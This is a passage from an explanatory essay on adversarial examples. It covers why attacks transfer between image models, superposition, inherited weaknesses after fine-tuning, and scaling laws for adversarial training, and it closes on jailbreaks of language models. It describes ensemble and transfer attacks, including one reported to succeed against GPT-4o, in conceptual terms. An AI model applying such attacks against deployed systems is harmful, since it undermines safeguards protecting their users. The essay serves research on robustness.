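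The part of this argument that relies on Ilyas and colleagues is too general. Some adversarial examples, such as Nakkiran's, contain no useful pattern, so it is hard to call a model's response to them reasonable. The comparison with illusions also has limits. Most illusions are special pictures, and people can often discover the error by measuring or looking again. An attacker can make a classifier fail with a small change to almost any photograph, and a classifier that answers in a single pass cannot look again. Gaziv and colleagues' results reduce this contrast, because changes to arbitrary photographs also altered what people reported. However, those changes were large enough that the reports may have been correct.

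The main point would also hold even if intelligence did lie on a single scale, because one absurd mistake would not determine a system's place on it, just as one wrong answer doesn't determine a student's mark. The system's place would depend on how many other tasks the same weakness affects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that such errors do not show a lack of general intelligence "on their own". Chollet and Marcus could accept this and reply that adversarial examples are one of several symptoms of a difficulty with unfamiliar situations, which would affect a great many goals and environments.

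The definition also allows robustness to count, because some environments contain people who want the system to fail, and a system that succeeds there as well is more general than one that does not. Robustness should matter a great deal for screening airport baggage but little for sorting holiday photographs. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no neutral way to weight goals and environments, the premise that general intelligence excludes adversarial failures is neither true nor false until someone specifies which goals and environments it covers.

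## What transfer between models is evidence of

According to the first premise of the limits argument, transfer is a sign that the fault lies in the training method. The strength of this evidence depends on how similar two models must be for an attack on one to work on the other, and on what could have made them similar.

### How alike two models have to be

Recall the linear model with 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.02 and a budget of 8/255. An attacker who moves every input in the most damaging direction shifts its score by about 1.93. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size, and their signs agree with the first model's on 60% of the inputs. The same changes then push the second model's score the intended way on 60% of the inputs and the opposite way on 40%. The difference, 20% of the original effect, remains:

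0.2 × 1.93 ≈ 0.39

Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by 0.035, so the transferred change shifts it about eleven times as much. If two models had unrelated weights, 50% of the signs would match, give or take about one percentage point. A 60% match is therefore a weak resemblance, but it would almost never occur by chance.

A shift of 0.39 does not always change the answer. In the earlier two-class example, a score of 0.85 corresponds to 70% confidence. The attack lowers the first model's confidence to 25%, but it lowers the second model's only to 61%, so the second model's answer stays the same. Flipping the answer takes a budget of about 3.5/255 on the first model and about 18/255, five times as much, on the second. This matches the ImageNet tests of 2016, in which very small distortions did not transfer well.

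The example also explains why attacks fitted to several models at once transfer better. Suppose the models agree because each has learned an imperfect copy of one common pattern of signs. If any two of them agree on 60% of the signs, each must match the common pattern on about 72%. A change that followed the common pattern would shift every model's score by about 0.86, which is just enough to flip the answer above. An attack fitted to one model follows that model's quirks as well as the common pattern. When an attack is fitted to many models, their quirks tend to cancel, so it follows the common pattern more closely.

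### What could make them alike

Researchers have suggested several reasons why an attack on one network should work on another. More than one may be right, but they lead to different predictions about when transfer should fail.

| Explanation | Why an attack should transfer | When it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | Models add up thousands of small effects, and the same task gives them similar weights | The weights are unrelated |
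| Shared non-robust features | Models rely on the same faint patterns that predict the label | The target has learned to ignore those patterns |
| Convergent representations | Good models come to describe images internally in similar ways | The models are poor, or their training differs too much |
| Superposition | Models pack many features into too few dimensions and arrange them alike | Different data have produced different arrangements |
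| High-dimensional class regions | Every image is close to every class in each model | No clear prediction |

Near-linearity explains why a weak resemblance between models has a large effect, but not where the resemblance comes from, which Goodfellow and colleagues attribute to the shared task. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object that linearity does not easily explain why iterated attacks beat one-step attacks, since they would have no advantage in a truly linear network. This is a good objection to linearity as a complete theory, but it concerns how well an attack works on the model it was made on. For an attack to transfer, the networks only need to be linear enough for many small effects to add up.

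Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks share non-robust features. If they do, an attack that reverses such a feature should change the target's internal description of the image as well as its final label. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested this in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). They altered each photograph until the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, a common image network, responded almost as it did to a different photograph. They then ran both pictures through twelve other networks and compared each network's two responses by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

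The similarity averaged 0.67 in one of the twelve networks, between 0.28 and 0.58 in seven, and below 0.1 in the other four. The middle figures are hard to interpret because some networks respond fairly similarly even to unrelated photographs. The low ones suggest that the attack hardly affected the features those networks use. Springer and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks may share few features, and that attacks transfer between them through a slight overlap or a few very vulnerable features. The linear example shows that a slight overlap can be enough for an attack to transfer.

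Attacks aimed at a chosen label also failed against some networks. With a budget of 16/255, attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 made eight other convolutional networks return the chosen label between 15% and 78% of the time. (A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture.) The rate was 3.9% against ViT, which uses the transformer design, and 0.4% against the caption-trained CLIP. Guessing among 1,000 labels would give 0.1%. Both models have adversarial examples of their own, but these were mostly different from ResNet-50's.

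### Why robust networks make better sources

Attacks transferred better when Springer and colleagues used a lightly adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the source. They produced the chosen label on ViT up to 36% of the time and on CLIP up to 27%, and the similarity of internal responses rose in all twelve networks. With much stronger adversarial training of the source, attacks on ordinary networks became less successful again. Springer and colleagues suggested that a very robust source does not use many of the faint patterns that ordinary networks rely on, so an attack built on it does not change those patterns. Against adversarially trained targets, attacks from ordinary sources failed, and success increased with the robustness of the source. The theory of shared features predicts both results, since an attack should transfer best when source and target rely on the same kind of pattern.

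Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar effect with more architectures and untargeted attacks. They used four small networks as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and limited perturbations to 16/255.

| Source | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
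| Ordinary | 33% | 48% |
| Adversarially trained | 27% | 13% |

These are raw accuracies, so they also reflect mistakes the targets would make on unaltered photographs. This does not affect comparisons within a column, where the targets are the same. Replacing ordinary sources with adversarially trained ones lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by 35 percentage points and that of ordinary targets by 6.

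Awad and colleagues describe this as a weakness that adversarially trained networks share. It also makes it harder to treat the amount of transfer as a measure of a common defect. Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack directly, so it presumably removes part of the defect, yet attacks built on the hardened network transfer better. One possible reason is that hardened networks rely more on patterns that people also use, as Gaziv and colleagues' experiments suggest. Some of the attacks at 16/255 may therefore have succeeded by making a picture look more like something else to people. Checking this would require asking people to label the same pictures.

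The idea of convergent representations goes further than shared faint patterns. Springer and colleagues mention a "universality" hypothesis, on which all neural networks would learn analogous features under the right conditions. If better models converge because they have found the same structure in the world, transfer between them would be a by-product of success. But the ordinary networks in their tests had little in common across architectures, although all were competent classifiers. Light adversarial training gave a network features that overlapped with those of other networks, which suggests that a network's training objective matters more for convergence than its accuracy.

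### Attacks built on many models

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that ran the 2016 ImageNet tests, measured how transfer depends on the number of source models. They attacked up to 64 image classifiers at once and tested the resulting images on other networks. Each attack aimed for a chosen label, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The success rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of sources, so going from 32 to 64 added about as many percentage points as going from one to two. The trend must eventually flatten because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

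Two other observations fit the idea that networks share a weak common pattern obscured by their individual quirks. When Liu and colleagues averaged the gradients of more and more ordinary networks, the gradients increasingly cancelled each other. As the number of source networks grew, the successful changes also became easier to interpret and more closely related in meaning to the chosen label. If the common part of the networks' errors were a meaningless fault, there would be no reason for it to look more like the target class as the quirks dropped out.

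The common pattern might still come from the dataset. The source and target models were all pretrained on ImageNet, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks their theory's assumption of independently drawn models. Three models that describe pictures in words, also trained on other data, resisted attacks built on a few classifiers. Attacks built on more source models succeeded more often, but the gain differed greatly among the three. Attacks built on image encoders from the CLIP family succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4o, a commercial model OpenAI released in 2024.

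Failed transfer is weak evidence that a model is safe, because an attack built on more models, or on models more similar to the target, may still succeed. Since adding source models can raise the transfer rate, a high rate from 64 sources does not show that any two of them are much alike.

### Interference between stored features

Stored features can also interfere with one another, which gives a more mechanical explanation of why separately trained networks make the same errors. In many theories, a feature such as "furry" corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activity, and the network measures how strongly the feature is present by how far the activity extends in that direction. A layer with 512 units can have only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.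 ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from a layer of 512 dimensions.

The cost is that every feature leaks into the ones it overlaps. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction (of length 1), the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all the other features i

Suppose 100 other features each overlap with "furry" by 0.1. An ordinary picture might contain three of them at full strength, which changes the "furry" reading by at most 0.3. An attacker who adds a tenth of each of the 100 changes it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as something fully furry would. As in the linear example, the attacker coordinates many small effects so that they add up.

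Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task simple enough to test this exactly. Each input listed amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence in total. They could therefore recalculate the correct label after an attack and count only cases where that label had not changed. The network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, which forced the class directions to overlap.

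Stevinson and colleagues derived the most effective change to the input from the overlaps and compared it with the changes that a standard iterated attack found. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions. With ninety classes in thirty dimensions it was 0.92, compared with zero for random changes. The arrangement of the feature directions depended on which inputs tended to occur together in the data, so networks trained on similar data had similar arrangements. As the arrangements became more alike, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%.

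The cause of transfer is fairly clear in this task because the researchers controlled the arrangement. On photographs, they could only check whether attacks had the structure the theory predicts, and they found that structure in vision transformers to which they had added a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition a "sufficient (though not necessary)" condition for adversarial vulnerability and present it as a complement to explanations based on the data.

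Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units and varied how often each feature occurred. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were mostly easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. They could not directly measure or control superposition in ResNet-18, so they used an indirect sign, which was how accurately a second network could break the activity down into separate features. The second network was more accurate on adversarially trained versions. They argue that superposition can in principle account for transfer as well, but their experiments compare how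 vulnerable networks are and don't test whether networks share adversarial examples.

Superposition could support either side of the scaling debate. A larger network could store the same features with less overlap, which would support Christiano's guess. But it could also store more features, and ordinary training does not favour the first outcome over the second.

### Nearness without transfer

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why adversarial examples exist. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. To collect samples for "cat", they start from images of random noise and adjust each one until the network gives "cat" a high enough probability. They then estimate the number of directions in which these images vary.

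One of their two estimates is the participation ratio. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the images along D independent directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

It equals D if the images vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary in only one. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2.

| Network | Dimensions of the image space | Natural images of one class | Images the network accepts |
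|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 10 | about 2,650 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |

Their other method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the ordinary network. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so they counted an image as accepted if it matched a caption about twice as well as real photographs usually do. The accepted images still looked like noise, and a caption of random letters gave about the same number of dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom". CLIP's very large training set evidently did not solve the problem.

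Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between machines and people "exponential misalignment". A region that extends in nearly all directions also comes close to nearly every point. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, each dimension it lacks adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. For CIFAR-10 images, that squared distance is about 500 if the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 if it extends in every direction. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of only about 3, so the model shows the trend but does not prove that such small attacks exist.

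As predicted, measurements on 18 networks showed that those with higher robust accuracy had accepted regions of fewer dimensions, and that random images lay further from those regions. In the most robust networks, the regions for a few classes had only around 100 dimensions, and some images sampled from those regions were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

It is less certain that the number of dimensions causes the vulnerability. The sampling starts from noise, which varies equally in every direction. If a tiny adjustment is enough to make the network confident, the adjusted images will vary almost as widely as the noise did, and the estimate will be near the maximum. The high dimension is supposed to explain why such small adjustments are enough, but it might instead be a result of them. The comparison with people is also uneven, because natural photographs of cats are only some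 of the images that a person would confidently call a cat. Including drawings and visibly noisy photographs would probably raise the human figure, though hardly to 3,060.

Whichever way the cause runs, images can lie close to a wrong class in two models without attacks transferring between them. If the second linear model shared only half its signs with the first, it would be just as easy to attack directly, because its own worst change would still shift the score by 1.93. But the first model's attack would affect it no more than random noise. CLIP is a real example. Its accepted regions fill almost the whole image space, so every picture should be close to every class, but attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 reached the chosen label only 0.4% of the time. The geometry may explain why each network has adversarial examples. Explaining why two networks share them requires a further reason why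 the shortest paths to the wrong class run in similar directions, such as shared features or similar interference.

### Shared ancestry

All these explanations depend on the models having learned separately, but many deployed models did not. Companies often fine-tune a public model, which means they continue its training on their own data. Fine-tuning starts from the public model's parameters, so the resulting model may have inherited its weaknesses.

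In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) measured this for speech recognition. They fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then attacked only the public models, using nearly inaudible changes to recordings, and played the altered recordings to the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models' average word error rate (wrong, missing and added words per 100 words of the correct transcript) rose from 16.4 to 92.6.

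In a separate test with two of the models, Nafez and colleagues extended the fine-tuning from 30 to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Errors on clean recordings fell steadily, but the error rate under attack dropped by only four to five points and stayed around 82%. They call the vulnerability fundamental rather than a result of too little data of the right kind. That conclusion is reasonable for fine-tuning, but the test cannot show that a model trained from scratch on the same 1,000 hours would have the same weakness. Fine-tuning makes small adjustments to an existing model, so it can improve transcripts while leaving most of the model's sensitivities in place.

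Changing the training objective lowered error rates much more. Ordinary adversarial training during fine-tuning reduced the average error rate under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%. A method aimed specifically at attacks on the public model reduced it to 27.8%, but raised errors on clean recordings from 16.4% to 18.9%. The improvement was smaller when the attacker applied the same defence to another copy of the public model and attacked that copy. In those tests, on Polish and Portuguese, error rates ranged from about 37% to 49%. Evidently, two models with the same starting point and the same defence still shared weaknesses.

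If ten products that use one speech model all fail on the same recording, this is closer to one observation than to ten. The shared failure matters a great deal for security, because an attacker can use the public version of the model to prepare an attack, but it is weak evidence that speech recognition in general has that weakness. Even networks trained from scratch are often only partly independent, because they share a dataset. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the choice of training images affected transfer more than the shape of the network did, although both sets came from the same collection.

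### From shared errors to a shared cause

Transfer is strong evidence against the explanation that adversarial examples are only accidents of individual training runs. Suppose someone considers three explanations equally likely: accidents, a defect in the method, and useful patterns that all the models have learned. Suppose also that widespread transfer has a probability of 1% if the errors are accidents and 80% under either of the other explanations. Observing transfer should then lower that person's probability for accidents from 33% to 0.6% and raise the other two to just under 50% each. Further transfer won't help choose between those two, because it is equally likely under both. The figures are invented, but the result does not depend on them as long as transfer is about equally likely under the two remaining explanations.

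Other observations can help distinguish between these explanations. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment supports the explanation that models share useful patterns. So does the finding that adversarial examples increasingly resemble the target class in attacks on many models. Someone who believes transfer shows a limit of scaling could still argue that relying on such patterns is the defect. That may be right, but it is a claim about what a model should use, which transfer rates cannot establish.

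The defender may also be wrong to rely on transfer as evidence, because a fault in the method could produce different adversarial examples in different models. For example, two linear models with unrelated weights fail on different inputs, but both fail because they add up thousands of small effects. The most direct evidence about the method is that ordinary training on natural images keeps producing networks that fail under direct attack, whatever their architecture. Low transfer to CLIP or ViT does not weaken that evidence, and high transfer within one family of networks adds little to it.

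Neither kind of evidence shows what happens as models grow. In the study by Awad and colleagues, the targets were larger than the sources, and the ordinary targets still classified only a third of the pictures correctly. Attacks found on a smaller network can therefore still work on a larger one, but without small targets for comparison, we can't tell whether size gave any protection. If the decline in transfer that Mądry and colleagues saw in larger digit networks also held for photographs, larger models would share fewer adversarial examples, but each could remain just as easy to attack directly.

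## Whether image models become robust as they grow

Transfer rates can't show whether larger models are harder to fool, but direct attacks on models of different sizes can. The answer depends on which kind of training a developer scales up. Ordinary training leaves almost no robustness to measure. RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of image classifiers, includes an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, but none under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The leaderboard's downloadable collection gives a similar result for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, whose accuracy falls from 76.5% to zero at 4/255. When *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared image classifiers on several qualities, AutoAttack pushed nearly all those without adversarial training below 10%, so the paper used weaker attacks for its main comparison.

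Studies of how worst-case robustness grows with scale therefore mostly use adversarially trained models. Someone who thinks adversarial training doesn't count as scaling could accept the limits argument's second premise on the evidence so far, at least for image classifiers of the sizes tested. Testing Christiano's guess requires scaling up adversarial training itself.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

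Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how robust adversarial training could make models on CIFAR-10 with much more data and computing power. They used eight sizes of WideResNet, a convolutional design common in this field, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has too few photographs for this, so each training run used 5 million to 100 million pictures made by image generators.

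They measured the quality of the synthetic pictures by their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and 0 would be a perfect match. They made seven datasets, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54, by changing the generator and the number of steps it took per picture.

They then fitted a formula for the loss on test pictures:

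L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other constants are fitted. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data. To account for picture quality, Bartoldson and colleagues in effect multiplied B by (1 + FID)^ζ and E by (1 + FID)^ε, where ζ and ε are also fitted constants. If the pictures are poor, a developer needs more of them to get the same benefit, and even an unlimited supply leaves a higher loss.

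With perfect synthetic pictures, the loss would level off at 0.48, the fitted value of E, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With pictures of FID 1.76, among the best available, it would level off at 0.56. The formula also predicted the losses on two datasets that Bartoldson and colleagues had not used to fit it, but it fitted the lowest-quality pictures badly.

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use the formula to decide how to divide it between a larger network and more pictures. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with the 6 × N × D commonly assumed for language models. The multiplier is so large mainly because a convolutional network applies each parameter at many positions in a picture, and training attacks every picture in ten steps before the network learns from it. With high-quality pictures, the best use of ten times the computation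 is a network about 3.0 times as large and a dataset about 3.3 times as large. With the worst pictures, a simpler fit gave a network 5.4 times as large and a dataset 1.9 times as large. These results are consistent with Christiano's view that robustness needs both capacity and data.

According to the formula, the previous leading run had used too large a network for its amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network less than a third the size, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. A much larger run, with 500 million training examples and more than 10²¹ operations, set the record of 73.7%. That network also classified 93.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, so adversarial training now reduces clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 much less than it did in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues' network got 87%.

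Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is nearly a billion times the computation of the record run, and would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. Gaining the remaining 16 or so percentage points would therefore require almost nine tenfold increases in computation. Each would add less than two points on average, with the early increases adding more than the late ones.

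### How much weight the forecast can bear

The largest run that Bartoldson and colleagues used for the fit took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the estimate of 10³⁰ is an extrapolation of more than nine orders of magnitude. The exact number is unreliable, but the conclusion that progress would take a very large amount of computation is much more reliable.

The predicted plateau also depends on the choice of formula, because any formula with a positive constant E must level off. One of the alternative fits, a simple power law without such a constant, predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations for the pictures with an FID of 1.76. That is below the 0.56 at which the formula with E levels off for the same pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues emphasise that their methods lead to similar conclusions, which is largely true of how to divide computation between network and data. But only the formula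 with E predicts a plateau at this level, and runs of around 10²⁰ operations are a weak basis for choosing between the two fits.

In a smaller study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) were similarly cautious about scale. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the study did not model the quality of the training pictures.

### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

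Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a plateau by testing whether people could classify the attacked pictures. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three team members and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, classified the attacked versions of these pictures, and the team members then classified the unaltered versions.

On average, the people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked pictures. Their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the same pictures before the attack. If they had classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

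Some of the attacked pictures no longer showed what their labels said. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, or about 7% of the whole test. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most participants made the same wrong choice as the network because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, while the rest showed nothing clear.

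| | All 10,000 pictures | The 9,273 valid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| People (estimated) | 90.5% | 96.5% |

Invalid pictures make the network look worse than it is, because it shouldn't be expected to label a picture a horse when people no longer see one. But removing them raises the scores of both people and the network by about six points, so the network still trails people by 17 points. On the full test, the network is about 26 points short of a perfect score. People would also miss nearly 10 of those points, and only the network misses the rest.

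The human figure comes from only three people, all of whom worked on the project, and nobody tested whether they would have classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly. More fundamentally, the 90% figure doesn't measure human robust accuracy, because the attack was aimed at the network and could fool people only by transfer.

90% may not be a fixed ceiling for networks either. If a future network classified pictures exactly as people do, AutoAttack would search for changes that mislead people too, and might find them for more than 10% of the pictures. The ceiling could therefore fall as networks become more like people, and the close match between the two 90% figures may be partly a coincidence. The study still establishes that a perfect score at 8/255 is the wrong goal, because some pictures changed within that budget have lost their original content.

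Both sides of the debate can use these results. A supporter of the limits argument can say that no realistic amount of computation would bring the present method to human level, even on tiny pictures in ten classes. A supporter of Christiano can answer that larger networks and datasets did make models more robust, and that the predicted plateau is near human performance. The results count against a strong version of the second premise, that scale makes no difference, but they support a practical version, that scale helps too slowly to solve the problem unless someone finds a much more efficient training method. Even a thousandfold gain in efficiency would only lower the 10³⁰ estimate to 10²⁷.

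### The records since then

The best results on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have improved more slowly over time. Each figure is the highest accuracy, among models published by that year, under the strongest attack reported to the leaderboard.

| Year | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

These gains came from better training methods and designs as well as from scale, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June. In 2024 another team modified that network and appeared to beat it, with 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. A stronger attack then reduced the modified network's accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the original's.

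Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher figure in their 2025 paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, with 74.97% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 95.8%. They used a vision transformer and added synthetic pictures to the training data. Other researchers had not confirmed the result on the leaderboard by April 2026, and the example of the modified network is a reason for some caution.

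Their paper also shows how much scale contributed. A medium-sized transformer trained for 2,000 epochs (an epoch is normally one pass through the training set) had a robust accuracy of 71.3%. A larger one trained for as long reached 72.2%, and the medium-sized one reached 72.5% when trained three times as long. The larger transformer reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs. Judging by the training speeds that Wu and colleagues give, that run took about 16 times as long as the first on the same hardware, for a gain of 3.7 points. That is about three points for each tenfold increase in training time, which is consistent with slow growth but gives little indication of where it would stop.

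The best published figure has risen by little more than one point since Bartoldson and colleagues made their forecast. This doesn't confirm a plateau at 90%, because no network has come close to that level. Progress on the leaderboard may also have stalled because researchers lost interest in the test. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models there, all published between 2018 and 2024.

On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, half as large. As of May 2026, the most robust network in the collection by Croce and colleagues was 59.7% accurate under attack and 78.6% accurate on unaltered pictures. The collection leaves out some leaderboard models, so the highest published figure may be greater.

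The ImageNet leaderboard includes several groups of networks, each from a single paper, that differ mainly in size. Comparing networks within a group shows the effect of size more clearly than comparing them across the whole leaderboard. In one group of four convolutional networks, robust accuracy rose with size from 49.5% to 52.4%, 56.1% and 57.7%. In an older group, a ResNet-18 scored 25.3%, a ResNet-50 scored 35.0%, and a wider network of the same depth as the ResNet-50 scored 38.1%. So larger adversarially trained networks are consistently more robust on ImageNet too. The best network in the older group is far less robust than the smallest in the newer one, so better methods have mattered at least as much as size.

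The forecast of 90% has no ImageNet counterpart. Bartoldson and colleagues say that others should test whether their results hold for different datasets and designs, such as vision transformers on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) describes the computation needed to attack every picture during training as the main obstacle to such work. It still finds "intriguing glimpses of promise" in earlier results from adding 50 million pictures on CIFAR-10 and from using larger networks on ImageNet.

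### Larger models and everyday changes

Models trained in the ordinary way become more reliable with scale when nobody optimises an attack against them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the pictures are altered.

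The paper tested models on pictures altered by random colour disturbances, two kinds of overlaid geometric mask, added objects, or common corruptions such as blur, and on artistic renditions of the same classes. Despite the paper's title, these were not adversarial examples of the kind discussed so far, because none was made by using a model's gradient to search for the worst change within a budget. The tests therefore provide a good deal of evidence about average-case performance on unusual pictures, but very little about worst-case performance.

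Across the 36 models, ten times as much training data went with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower. The fitted line is

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

The line for data gives a rate of about 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 23% for one trained on 22 billion. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rate 13.4 points lower. These two effects overlap, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger (the correlation was 0.59). Zimmerli and colleagues point out that the line for data doesn't account for this, so the benefit of data alone may be smaller than 3.2 points.

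Individual models often departed from the trend. The most robust was the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained without labels on a carefully selected set of images. Attacks on it succeeded only 10.3% of the time. Two SigLIP models were nearly as robust but had trained on about 155 times as much data. Most versions of CLIP were less robust than the amount of their training data would suggest. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of images and captions collected from the web. Bartoldson and colleagues similarly found that poor synthetic images limit the benefit of more data.

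Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three ResNet-50 networks further on pictures with geometric masks. The networks learned to ignore masks with new patterns but not masks in new colours. Even for these fairly mild changes, training on one kind did not teach the networks to ignore irrelevant marks in general. Six people given unlimited time still classified more than 93% of the pictures correctly under the heaviest masks, while several models began to fail under the lightest.

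Robustness to everyday changes and robustness to attacks can move in opposite directions. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified between 22% and 39% correctly. Fog is an extreme case, and adversarial training helps on average across the standard set of corruptions. But the example shows why better results on corrupted pictures are not evidence that a model is harder to attack.

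### Shape bias and human-like errors

Larger models might also look at pictures more as people do, which would be another possible sign of progress. If a picture shows the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, most people call it a cat, but ordinary ImageNet networks tend to call it an elephant. A model's shape bias is the share of such choices that follow the outline. Reports that very large vision models have a stronger shape bias have raised hopes that scale will make machine vision more like human vision, and so more robust.

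Shape bias may well help with everyday changes, since blur or noise often damages fine texture but leaves the outline visible. In the collection by Croce and colleagues, three ResNet-50 networks from a paper on increasing shape bias classified 40% to 46% of corrupted ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 39% for a standard ResNet-50. The paper's title claims that more shape bias improves "robustness", but these figures measure robustness to corruptions, not to attacks.

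A test of shape bias shows a model fixed pictures in which shape and texture conflict, and records which cue it follows, with no attacker altering the pictures. A model that always follows shape could still be fooled about which shape it sees, because tiny coordinated pixel changes can add up in a network that responds to outlines as well as in one that responds to textures. Measuring how much shape bias protects a model therefore requires attacking it directly, and the zero scores of ordinary networks under AutoAttack give no reason to assume that the protection is large.

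Making a network robust can make some of its errors more like people's, because an attacker then has to change things that people also notice. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues' network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class for 39% of the invalid pictures. These made up only about 280 of the network's 2,629 errors, or 11%. In most of the other errors, at least two participants, or one confident participant, could still recognise the original object.

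*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes the converse point in its title. It studies four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer that keeps 49.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. If robust networks can still categorise pictures differently from people, and networks that rely on shape can still be easy to attack, then neither robustness nor human-like categorisation can be used to measure the other. A larger model that makes more human-like mistakes may be a better model of human vision, but the second premise of the limits argument is about how often attacks succeed.

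## Whether language models become robust as they grow

Image networks trained against attacks become more robust as they grow, but only slowly, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect the computation needed to become prohibitive. Language models are a more relevant test of the limits argument's second premise, because developers have scaled them much further and they handle far more kinds of tasks. Words can't change by 3% as pixels can, so attacks on text usually add visible words or strings of symbols. The result is still an adversarial example if a person would ignore the addition and answer correctly.

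### Ability and restraint

Some attacks make a language model answer wrongly, such as by classifying an obvious spam email as genuine. This is a failure of ability, since the model could not do the task on that input. Other attacks make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to commit a crime. If the explanation is correct, the model understood the request and used what it knew, so this failure of restraint is little evidence of a limit on capability.

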